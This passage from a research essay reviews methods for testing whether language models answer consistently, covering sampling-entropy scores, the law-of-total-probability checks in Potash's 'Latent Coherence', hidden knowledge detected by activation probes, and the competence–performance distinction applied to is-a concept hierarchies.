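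They therefore wrote 175 short questions that have a clear answer or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question and let it answer in its own words, so a model could say that it had no preference. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then grouped the answers into incompatible positions, meaning positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the groups:

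*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*,

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. Twenty compatible answers score 0, a split of 19 to 1 scores 0.20, and an even split into two positions scores 0.69.

The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic chat models averaged 0.06. Each took a single position on between 71 and 94 percent of the questions. Models the researchers had trained further on narrow and often harmful data were much less consistent. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times when asked who it was, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. That version averaged 0.89 over all the questions.

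None of the questions concerns a concept hierarchy, and the main test never compares answers to different questions, so it couldn't detect a broken chain of is-a edges. Graham and colleagues also say that a low score doesn't show that a model is coherent, because they chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse. Still, two parts of the method would work well for testing hierarchies. A third answer, such as "it depends on the sense", would let a model with no settled view say so consistently. Reporting how many questions show no variation, as well as the average, would help separate occasional slips from edges on which the model has no settled view. If slips were spread evenly at a rate of 2.6 percent, 20 yes/no samples per edge would all agree on only 59 percent of edges. If 11.4 percent of edges were unsettled and the rest never varied, the samples would all agree on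 about 89 percent.

A smaller test put 20 factual questions to the models, both neutrally and with two irrelevant additions each, such as the offer of a tip. Each chat model kept to a single position on at least 17 of the 20. When a model's answers did vary appreciably, most of the variation appeared between repeats of the same framing, so the additions weren't the main cause. This is some reason to repeat each wording in a hierarchy test before attributing a mixed cluster to the change in wording.

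The paper also challenges evidence that larger models are less coherent. Hägele and colleagues had divided models' errors into a systematic part and a random part, and reported that the random share grows with size. Graham and colleagues show that for multiple-choice questions this share is roughly

(1 − share of samples giving the commonest answer) ÷ (1 − share giving the correct answer).

The incoherence measure mixes consistency with agreement with an answer key. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine scores 1, the maximum for incoherence, because its most common answer is correct, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine is exactly as consistent but scores 0.125. On the same data, four other measures of inconsistency, three of which don't use the answer key, were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in all three families tested. This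 weakens any general presumption that larger models are less consistent, but it doesn't show that they organise concepts better.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, comes closer to testing whether separate judgments fit together. One of his items describes a newspaper that is either careful or careless, and reports about whether a textile plant will close. In separate conversations, he asked each model for the probability that the plant would close, the probability that the newspaper was careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The answers should obey the law of total probability:

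*P*(closes) = *P*(careful) × *P*(closes if careful) + *P*(careless) × *P*(closes if careless).

With the correct figures for that item, this gives a chance of closure of 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gave those four probabilities but put the chance of closure at 0.40 would be incoherent. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, which here would be 0.41.

To separate noise from persistent incoherence, he also asked some items in three wordings. Gaps of +0.3, −0.3 and 0 average out, so asking again would help, whereas three gaps of +0.3 mean that the judgments themselves conflict. An average of three gaps still contains some noise, so he subtracted a third of the noise variance from the mean squared average gap and took the square root.

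GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 and similar amounts of noise, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.11 for GLM, with a confidence interval for GLM that included zero. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent of the seven models, with average gaps of 0.08 and 0.12, or less than two percentage points of probability.

Longer reasoning did not predict better coherence. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 used about 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok, GLM and Gemini used between 4,400 and 7,200 and were less coherent. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each item within a single model. Answers to the wording that drew the longest reasoning were neither more nor less coherent than answers to the other two.

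This doesn't conflict with the low incoherence scores of some reasoning models in the Mancoridis test. All seven of Potash's models reasoned before answering, so he could compare only different amounts of reasoning. Reasoning may also help less across separate conversations. A model can check its steps within one answer, but it can't see what it said in another conversation, so its answers will be consistent only if it reaches the same view each time.

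His items supplied their own facts about invented plants and newspapers, and none tests a concept hierarchy. The nearest equivalent would be to describe a person and ask, in separate conversations, how likely she is to be a surgeon and how likely she is to be a medical specialist. A model that accepts that every surgeon is a medical specialist should never rate "surgeon" as more likely. Repeating the questions in three wordings would show whether a violation persists.

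### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also know something but fail to produce it no matter how often we ask. In 2025, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure this hidden knowledge of facts. For each question, they paired every right answer they collected with every wrong one, and measured the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They did this separately with two kinds of scores, the probabilities the model gives the answers and the output of a probe that reads the model's activations.

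In the three open models studied, the score from the activations was on average 40 percent higher in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts, so counting correct outputs would have missed that knowledge.

For a concept hierarchy, this matters most when the model has to name concepts. A crawler that prompts for kinds of goat may miss one that the model would recognise. This explains wrong answers to yes/no questions less well, because the model only has to produce "yes" or "no" and doesn't have to retrieve a rare name. The study also measured the truth of separate facts, so it shows that the hidden answers agree with a reference, but not that they are consistent with each other. The probe was trained on answers labelled right or wrong, so a similar probe for is-a edges would need the same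 controls as any other probe.

### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence because of a noise in the street still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model might have a sound concept hierarchy but give bad answers because something else went wrong.

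This explanation works when we can identify what else is causing the errors and vary it. For example, when given two made-up animals, GPT-J usually gave the property to the last one mentioned, so it wasn't just guessing. Someone who thinks GPT-J is competent can predict that moving the irrelevant animal will remove much of the error, and researchers can test that. GPT-4o's failed rhyme is similar, because the model recognised afterwards that the words didn't rhyme.

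The explanation becomes untestable when every success counts as competence and every failure as performance. Model C denied that a pediatric surgeon is a medical specialist after accepting both premises. This could be a slip by a model that knew the answer, but if the model gives the same denial in 20 samples of every wording and also exempts pediatric surgeons from rules about specialists, its behaviour no longer gives any evidence that it knew. A sceptic's position also becomes untestable if they call every correct answer memorised, including answers about daxable sparrows.

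To keep the claim testable, its defender should say in advance which change will remove the errors, and that change must not supply the missing edge. Taking the majority answer from several samples, shortening the question, and removing a distracting sentence all qualify. Putting the correct edges in the prompt, as the IBM researchers did, does not. Adding definitions may not qualify either, because they often name the broader concept.

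The defender should also say in advance which hierarchy the model has. Otherwise, they can take whichever answers stay the same after the change and call those the model's "real" view. Like any fitted hierarchy, it should predict answers left out of the fit, and the remaining errors should be more common where there is an identifiable obstacle.
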